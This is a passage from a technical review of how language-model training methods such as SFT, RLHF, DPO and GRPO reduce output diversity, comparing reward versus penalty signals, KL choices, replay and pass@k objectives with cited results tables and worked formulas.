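Other tasks need the variety that training removes. GPT-4.1 mini preferred stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's 97 per cent of the time, so someone who wants a single story is better off with the trained models, but someone who asks them for sixteen gets the equivalent of fewer than three different ones. Groups lose variety too. If a whole class asks for a story on one theme, each student may be satisfied with a story much like everybody else's.

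For contested questions, the concern is that everyone gets the same point of view. The effective number of answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6, but this doesn't show which views disappeared, since a model could appear uniform while giving opposing opinions in similar words, or varied while defending one opinion with many different examples. On the logical measure, Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues can't say whether Think's contradictions reflect a real range of opinion or inconsistency.

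Repeated sampling also depends on variety. In majority voting, a model answers a question several times and its most common answer is used. Voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics from 56 to 80 per cent, but raised Think's only from 93.0 to 93.4. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning, which each solved about 49 per cent of the algebra problems at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied as Think's, and voting added 15 points to its accuracy, compared with 7 for Think.

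Sampling solutions that take different approaches helps more than sampling solutions that differ only in phrasing. Sangmook Lee and colleagues built sets of candidate solutions that were equal in size and expected quality but covered different numbers of approaches. Sets with more approaches did better on majority voting, selection of the best candidate by a model, and pass@k. Further tests showed that this benefit is mainly limited to problems where the model can carry out the alternative approaches successfully.

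Instruct's training raised the share of MBPP problems solved at the first attempt to 38 per cent, from 24 per cent for the base model. It did not raise the share solved within 16 attempts, which was 54 per cent for the base model and 53 per cent for Instruct. Think did better than both, solving 44 per cent at the first attempt and 58 per cent within 16, although its correct programs were even more alike in structure than Instruct's.

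## Which training signals reduce diversity, and which preserve it

Olmo 3 lost most of its output diversity during SFT, which uses no bad answers. Reinforcement learning experiments similarly suggest that rewarding good answers reduces diversity more than penalising bad ones does. A separate problem is that RLHF and DPO can turn a modest majority preference into near-certainty. Researchers have proposed remedies for both problems, and some would be compatible with a ranking loss.

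### How a reward affects other good answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split reinforcement learning into two halves. The model writes solutions to mathematics problems, and a program gives each one a reward of +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. One version of the training uses only the right solutions, and the other uses only the wrong ones. Suppose the model has written a token with probability $p$, and another possible token $j$ had probability $p_j$. One step then changes their logits in proportion to these amounts:

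| Signal | Token the model wrote | Any other token $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $+p(1-p)$ | $-p_j\,p$ |
| Penalty | $-p(1-p)$ | $+p_j\,p$ |

The update in the penalty row is the unlikelihood update multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the penalized token. Like unlikelihood, it raises the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The factor $1-p$ makes it weak against tokens with a probability close to 1, such as ordinary grammar inside a wrong solution.

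Suppose a model can begin its solution to 25 × 16 with "Double" or "Add", which both lead to 400, or with "Guess", which leads to a wrong answer. The table shows one large training step after a single sample. The training loss divides by the sampled token's probability at the time of sampling, so the push is $1-p$ on that token and $p_j$ on each of the others.

| Opening word | Before | "Double" rewarded | "Guess" penalised |
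|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Add | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Guess | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Rewarding the opening "Double" makes "Add" less likely, although both are equally good, while penalizing a bad opening raises the probability of both equally. Zhu and colleagues argue that repeated rewards concentrate probability on the correct solutions a model happens to find early.

This difference must come from training on a few samples at a time, along with details such as making several updates on each batch. With unlimited samples, both signals would push the model in the same direction. The probabilities of all right and all wrong solutions add up to one, so making right solutions more likely is the same as making wrong ones less likely.

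If a model always solves the problem, half the time by doubling and half by adding, penalties don't change it because it makes no mistakes. Rewarding one sampled "Double" with a step of the same size raises the probability of that opening from 0.5 to 0.73. The model is then more likely to sample "Double" again and be rewarded for it again. GRPO avoids this particular case because it makes no change when every answer in a group has the same score.

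GRPO can still lose good answers by chance, as Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) showed in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*. They simulated a model with 300 possible answers, including two groups of correct ones. Even when the two groups started out equally likely and earned equal rewards, their probabilities diverged, generally faster with fewer samples per step. Of 900 runs, some with unequal groups, 832 reached a point within 1,000 steps where one group would supply less than one sample per step on average. Only 2.6 per cent of those groups recovered within the next 200 steps. The simulation combined rewards and penalties, so although it is evidence that limited sampling can reduce diversity, it doesn't isolate the effect of rewards.

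### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu and colleagues tested the two halves on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using eight sampled solutions to each of 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives pass@k on held-out MATH problems and on AIME 2025, a hard American math competition.

| Training | MATH: pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | AIME: pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
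| Rewards only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| Penalties and weak rewards | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 29.7 | 56.7 |

Training with penalties alone raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, although the model never trained on a correct solution. With 256 attempts, it solved as many problems as the base model. Training with rewards alone also improved first-attempt accuracy but lowered accuracy at 256 attempts by 5.7 points. The MATH results are stronger evidence than those on AIME, which has only 30 problems, so the gap there between penalties and GRPO at 256 attempts is just one problem.

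Entropy followed the same pattern, staying close to the base model's under penalties, falling quickly under rewards, and ending up in between under PPO and GRPO. Neither measure counts different solution methods, but a model that solves more problems with one attempt and fewer with 256 must have lost some useful diversity.

The method in the last row of the table multiplies the rewards by 0.1 and leaves the penalties at full strength. It matched PPO's first-attempt accuracy on MATH and kept nearly all the benefit of repeated attempts. It was also more stable than training on penalties alone, where performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates.

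On a second model, Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode switched off, training with penalties alone reached 94.0 per cent on MATH at the first attempt, compared with 93.9 for GRPO. Training with rewards alone brought no improvement. The model had scored 94.5 with reasoning switched on before this training, so it already had the ability. That favours penalty-only training, which can only redistribute probability among things the model already tends to write.

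### Where either signal alone fails

A reply appeared in December 2025. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the split on three models and compared it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both signals. The results depended on the model:

- On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either signal helped, but less than both together. Penalties alone only equalled DAPO on pass@32.
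- On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, either signal alone made performance worse, and it kept getting worse as training continued.
- On Qwen3-8B-Base, rewards alone taught the model to guess answers without working them out. Penalties alone brought no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters.

The garbling shows the limit of redistributing probability towards tokens the model already rated as likely. Each penalty favours the next most probable token, but if that token also ends up in a wrong solution, it loses probability too. On problems the model can't solve, this can continue until only irrelevant tokens are left to gain probability.

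The two studies disagree more about accuracy than about diversity. Xinyu Tang and colleagues also found that entropy fell quickly under rewards alone and stayed higher under penalties. They report that penalties led the model to write more word sequences it had never written before, though this measure would also count garbled text as new. The best balance in their tests gave rewards half the weight of penalties, while Zhu and colleagues gave rewards a tenth of the weight of penalties.

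Their most useful result for other methods came from changing the weight of particular tokens, according to how probable the model thought them:

| Signal given more weight | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|
| Reward for probable tokens in right solutions | Falls faster |
| Reward for improbable tokens in right solutions | Rises |
| Penalty for probable tokens in wrong solutions | Rises |
| Penalty for improbable tokens in wrong solutions | Falls |

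Whether a training signal is a penalty or a reward doesn't by itself determine its effect on diversity. Penalising something the model rarely writes concentrates its probability on fewer outputs, which is the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described. Training on the model's own samples, unlike training on a fixed set of rejected answers, gives some protection against this, because the model seldom writes improbable tokens and so is seldom penalised for them.

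### Checkers that can only reject

Penalties have another advantage when a checker can reliably detect mistakes but can't confirm success. A program can pass a few tests and still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that between 21 and 65 per cent of Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the public tests were incorrect, depending on the benchmark. Rewarding every pass would reinforce these errors.

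Their method, NOPO, penalises only the rejected answers and adds two restraints. For a rejected answer $y$, the loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The push against the answer's log likelihood starts at 1 and fades as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before. NOPO then multiplies the loss by the share of answers to the same prompt that passed. If 4 of 16 passed, the weight is 0.25. If none passed, the weight is zero, so the model isn't pushed away from failed answers when it has no passing answers to move towards. In the NOPO experiments, penalties without this weight did worse on both the training benchmark and others.

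The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Penalties and weak rewards | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

NOPO solved many problems that the base model had not solved in 512 attempts, so it did more than preserve variety. However, its first-attempt accuracy was ten points lower than GRPO's. A developer who can run each attempt against a full set of tests and keep whichever one works would prefer NOPO, while someone who wants one answer would prefer GRPO.

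Jiacheng Xu and colleagues also tried using a language model to check mathematics answers. About 96 per cent of the answers it rejected were wrong, but it rejected only around an eighth of all the wrong answers. On the larger Qwen3-8B, mathematics was the only benchmark where GRPO came out slightly ahead.

### From checkable answers to dialogue

CRINGE also moves probability to tokens that the model already ranks highly, so how much variety it preserves depends on what those tokens are. Qwen2.5-Math could already solve 97 per cent of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so the probability taken from wrong solutions could move to correct ones. A chatbot trained on forum arguments may rank another insult next, or a stock apology like those in CRINGE's sample replies.

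Labels are also less reliable in dialogue than in mathematics, where answers can be checked. Toxicity classifiers often reject harmless text that is in African-American English or mentions a minority, and training a model against that text would remove variety that developers want to keep. The bad replies in CRINGE's first round also come from a fixed dataset, though later rounds use the model's own replies and so are closer to reinforcement learning.

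The experiments with mathematics also provide little evidence about the SFT half of CRINGE's training. The good replies in that half come from a dataset, so the model can't reinforce its own lucky samples, but SFT can reduce diversity in other ways. Zheng and colleagues measured a slight gain in variety for CRINGE, which is weak evidence that penalties preserve variety.

The distinction between rewards and penalties does not apply cleanly to ranked answers. Zhu and colleagues point out that when a reward model supplies the scores and training subtracts the average, the same answer can count as good in one batch and bad in another. RRHF's middle-ranked candidates are ambiguous in the same way.

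### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

People often disagree about which answer is better. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worked out in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* what RLHF and DPO do with such disagreement. If a share $p$ of people prefer answer $y$ to the only alternative, the ideal result of either method is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\; p^{1/\beta}$$

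where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a geometric solution to a problem and 40 per cent prefer one with coordinates, and the reference model writes each half the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60/40 split means that the geometric solution's reward is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405.
2. The optimum divides this gap by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the result is 4.05.
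3. The geometric solution therefore becomes $e^{4.05}$, or about 58, times as likely as the other. The model writes it 98.3 per cent of the time.

If a particular problem can be solved only with coordinates, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts uses them would then be about 24 per cent. At the original rate of 40 per cent per attempt, at least one would almost certainly use them.

The KL penalty limits this somewhat. If the reference model had preferred coordinates by nine to one, the optimum would be 86 per cent geometric instead of 98. But $\beta$ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so the formula raises people's preferences to at least the tenth power.

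An exact tie stays a tie, however small $\beta$ is. Slocum and colleagues suggest that RLHF would choose one of two synonyms nearly every time even if people had no strong preference between them. If people split 52/48 and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula predicts that the model will choose the preferred synonym 69 per cent of the time, a clear bias but far from a collapse. With $\beta = 0.01$ the figure is 99.97 per cent, so the claim holds only for weak penalties. Real training may also stop well short of the optimum.

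Amplifying the majority can be useful when disagreement is only noise. If people misread an answer 40 per cent of the time, developers want the model to follow the other 60 per cent. Raters of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and Slocum and colleagues cite work that attributes much of this to random error. But the method can't distinguish a mistake from a minority opinion, since both look the same in the data.

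### Controlling entropy separately

A KL penalty does two jobs. It discourages answers that the reference model finds unlikely, and it rewards the model for spreading its probability. Standard training gives both jobs the same weight, $\beta$. Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues' remedy, keeps $\beta$ for the first and introduces $\alpha$ for the second. The loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

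and the ideal result is $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = \beta$, this is ordinary DPO. The table continues the 60/40 example with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1.

| $\alpha$ | Geometric solutions | Coordinate solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (DPO) | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.4 | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |

Raising $\alpha$ resembles raising the sampling temperature, but it acts on whole answers. A higher temperature flattens the probability distribution at every token, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, a DPO model kept naming her Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, it varied the names, but one sample ended in fragments of computer code. A model trained with Soft Preference Learning varied the names with much less damage to the text.

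Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the Helpful and Harmless data and compared 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They measured the trade-off between diversity and quality in nine ways, pairing each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off than DPO sampled at a higher temperature in all nine, and in six it also beat methods that restrict sampling to plausible tokens. Quality still fell as diversity rose, and the best settings were well below $\alpha = 1$.

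Plain DPO did better on easy and medium mathematics problems. On the hardest school-level problems, Soft Preference Learning solved 10 per cent more than DPO when each model had 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's result with only 84. It costs almost the same as DPO, but developers fix $\alpha$ before training, so trying another value means training again, whereas temperature can be changed for every request.

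### Preferring rare good answers

Developers can also keep the same loss and change which pairs of answers they train on. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin and colleagues divide several answers to one prompt by quality, then train the model to prefer the rarest good answer over the most common bad one.

Suppose a model writes ten stories about a doctor. Five are good stories about Amelia that score 0.9, one is a good story about Emma that scores 0.8, three are dull stories about Amelia that score 0.4, and one is nonsense that scores 0.1. The usual pair would have a good Amelia story as the preferred example and the nonsense as the rejected one, so training on it would reward what the model already writes most and penalise what it hardly ever writes. The diverse pair instead has the Emma story as the preferred example and a dull Amelia story as the rejected one.

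Xinyu Tang and colleagues' token experiments support this choice, because rewarding improbable good tokens and penalising probable bad ones both raised entropy. Their evidence comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it supports the principle but not this particular method. The choice slightly lowers the quality of each preferred answer, here from 0.9 to 0.8, and requires enough samples to tell which answers are rare. It also relies more heavily on the judge, because the method would select an unusual answer that had been scored too highly.

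### Penalties for abandoning a solution

The direction of the KL divergence also affects diversity. RLHF uses reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which averages over the trained model's answers. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the reference model's answers. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both models with their average. If the reference model uses two methods equally often and training makes one of them rare, forward KL penalizes the change more than reverse KL does.

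| Probability of the rarer method | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.19 |
| 0.0001 | 0.69 | 3.91 | 0.22 |

Reverse KL barely changes once a method is rare, because the trained model hardly ever uses it. Forward KL grows without limit as the method becomes rarer, so the penalty for abandoning it completely is very large. Jensen–Shannon divergence stays below a fixed limit, as reverse KL does here, but it still depends on answers that only the reference model would write.

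*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this difference. The starting model first attempts each problem eight times. On the problems it nearly always solves, it is trained only to stay close to its original solutions. On the rest, it is trained by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, trained to write database queries on the BIRD benchmark. Spider is another set of database tasks, and the last column averages pass@k (with $k$ from 8 to 64) over six mathematics benchmarks not used in training.

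| Training | BIRD, single answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On BIRD, forward and reverse KL performed almost equally, and every method lost some of the base model's success within 16 attempts (pass@16). The two differed much more on other tasks, where reverse KL did not reduce forgetting on Spider and made it worse in mathematics. Using all the problems for both purposes raised pass@16 on BIRD to 76.6, above the base model, but reduced single-answer accuracy to 57.4.

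Long Li and colleagues report that their method uses a similar amount of compute to GRPO. The starting model's solutions and their likelihoods don't change, so training can reuse stored values instead of keeping a reference model in memory. The extra computation is generating eight solutions per problem before training begins.

A model's original solutions also become less relevant as it improves. *DyJR* (2026) therefore applies a Jensen–Shannon penalty to correct solutions from the previous eight training steps. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it averaged 34.1 per cent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 29.8 for GRPO. In the same set-up, forward KL scored 32.5, reverse KL 29.4 and an ordinary entropy bonus 29.7, though each of these alternatives was run only once. The scores show that preserving recent solutions helped the model learn, but they do not measure how varied its final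 answers were.

The entropy bonus did poorly because, according to Zhu and colleagues' derivation, it makes probable tokens less likely and improbable ones more likely regardless of quality. It therefore promotes nonsense as readily as a good alternative.

### Bringing back lost solutions

Once a good solution has become too rare to sample, neither rewards nor penalties can reach it. Wen-Zhi Li and colleagues address this with targeted adaptive replay, published in October 2026. Before training, the starting model writes 128 solutions to each problem. The software keeps up to three right ones that differ most in embedding distance. During GRPO training, it applies SFT to a stored solution only if the solution has become less likely than it was at the start. If $b$ is the average fall in log probability per token, the strength is

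$$\max(0,\; 1 - e^{-b})$$

A solution whose tokens are typically half as likely as before gets a strength of 0.5, and a solution that has become more likely gets a strength of 0. Within a solution, the tokens whose probability has fallen most get the most weight.

The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5 1.5B. "Constant replay" applies ordinary SFT to the stored solutions throughout training. The diversity column shows embedding distance among eight solutions.

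| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 59.9 | 0.076 |
| GRPO | 37.9 | 60.2 | 0.055 |
| GRPO with constant replay | 37.6 | 59.3 | 0.069 |
| GRPO with adaptive replay | 41.2 | 61.1 | 0.064 |

Adaptive replay recovered a little under half of the diversity that GRPO had removed. Constant replay recovered more but lost the gain in accuracy, apparently because it kept the model too close to its old solutions. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, adaptive replay recovered about two thirds of the lost diversity and raised pass@8 by 1.5 points over GRPO, but raised pass@1 by only 0.1 points.

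The same experiments show that diversity scores can be misleading on their own. One method that explicitly rewards varied solutions raised the smaller model's embedding diversity from 0.080 to 0.202, while its first-attempt accuracy fell from 20.9 to 5.3 per cent. Embedding distance is also a poor measure of whether solutions use different mathematical methods, so some of the recovered diversity may only be differences in wording.

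Sampling is the most compute-intensive part of replay. At 128 solutions for each of 7,500 problems, the starting model has to generate 960,000 solutions before training begins. Replay also can't restore a method that is missing from those samples. Wen-Zhi Li and colleagues tested only these two small models.

### Rewarding a set of attempts

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) trains a model to get at least one right answer among $k$ attempts, so a wrong answer also gets some credit if the other attempts are likely to succeed. For example, if the model makes four attempts, the target is pass@2 and only one attempt is right, that attempt gets 0.5 and the wrong ones get 0.17 each. If three are right, all four get 0.5, because any two attempts would include a right answer. Right and wrong attempts then earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the model to concentrate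 further on a solution that already works.

Training Gemma 2 9B on MATH for pass@8 instead of pass@1 raised pass@16 from 42.6 to 48.4 per cent but lowered pass@1 from 22.2 to 20.7 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, pass@16 rose by 5.1 points and pass@1 fell by 2.5. Walder and Karkhanis report that starting with a high $k$ and lowering it during training can improve both measures.

### What a ranking loss could use

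The majority problem affects some ranking losses more than others, and the original SLiC-HF may suffer less from it than DPO. Suppose again that people split 60/40 between two answers that start out equally likely. SLiC-HF's hinge loss is lowest when the majority answer's log-probability exceeds the other's by exactly the margin. With a margin of 1, the majority answer becomes $e$ times as likely as the other, which gives it 73 per cent of their combined probability. The table gives the same calculation for the other methods, and for a reward model that always ranks the majority answer first.

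| Method | People's own 60/40 labels | Reward model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 98% | Approaches 100% |
| Hinge with reference model, $\beta$ = 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Soft Preference Learning, $\alpha$ = 0.2 | 88% | Approaches 100% |
| SLiC-HF, margin 1 | 73% | 73% |
| RRHF, 20-token answers | 58% | Approaches 100% |

These figures come from applying the formulas to one isolated pair, not from experiments, and the SLiC-HF row omits its SFT term. RRHF's result depends almost entirely on its SFT term. With human labels, that term trains the model to give each answer as often as people prefer it. A reward model turns a 60/40 split into a fixed order, so RRHF then trains the model to give the majority answer every time. Soft Preference Learning can't recover the minority preference either, because the labels no longer record it. Developers who want to preserve disagreement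 would therefore have to keep the individual judgements.

The easiest remedy is to choose rarer good answers, since this changes only the data. SLiC-HF already samples eight summaries and could pair a rare good one with a common bad one. In RRHF, the more important change would be to use the SFT term to train the model on a rare candidate above a quality threshold, instead of always on the highest-scoring one.

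Forward KL would fit too, because it is SFT under another name:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \text{constant} - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the SFT loss on answers drawn from the starting model. RRHF includes such answers in its candidate lists but applies SFT to only one of them. Applying SFT to every good candidate would help keep alternatives likely, including those the ranking loss makes less likely. The replay results suggest doing this only for candidates that have become less likely than they were under the starting model. This requires storing each token's starting log probability but not keeping a second model in memory.

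Controlling entropy separately requires the reference model's likelihoods, which developers can also compute in advance. In SLiC-HF, a smaller margin would have a similar effect without requiring those likelihoods. In the example, a margin of 0.5 lowers the majority answer's share from 73 to 62 per cent, but it also weakens the model's preference where people agree.

Training on penalties alone and rewarding sets of attempts are a poorer fit for RRHF and SLiC-HF. Both techniques need fresh samples and a checker that can at least reject wrong answers. Adding either one would bring back the sampling during training that RRHF and SLiC-HF were designed to avoid.
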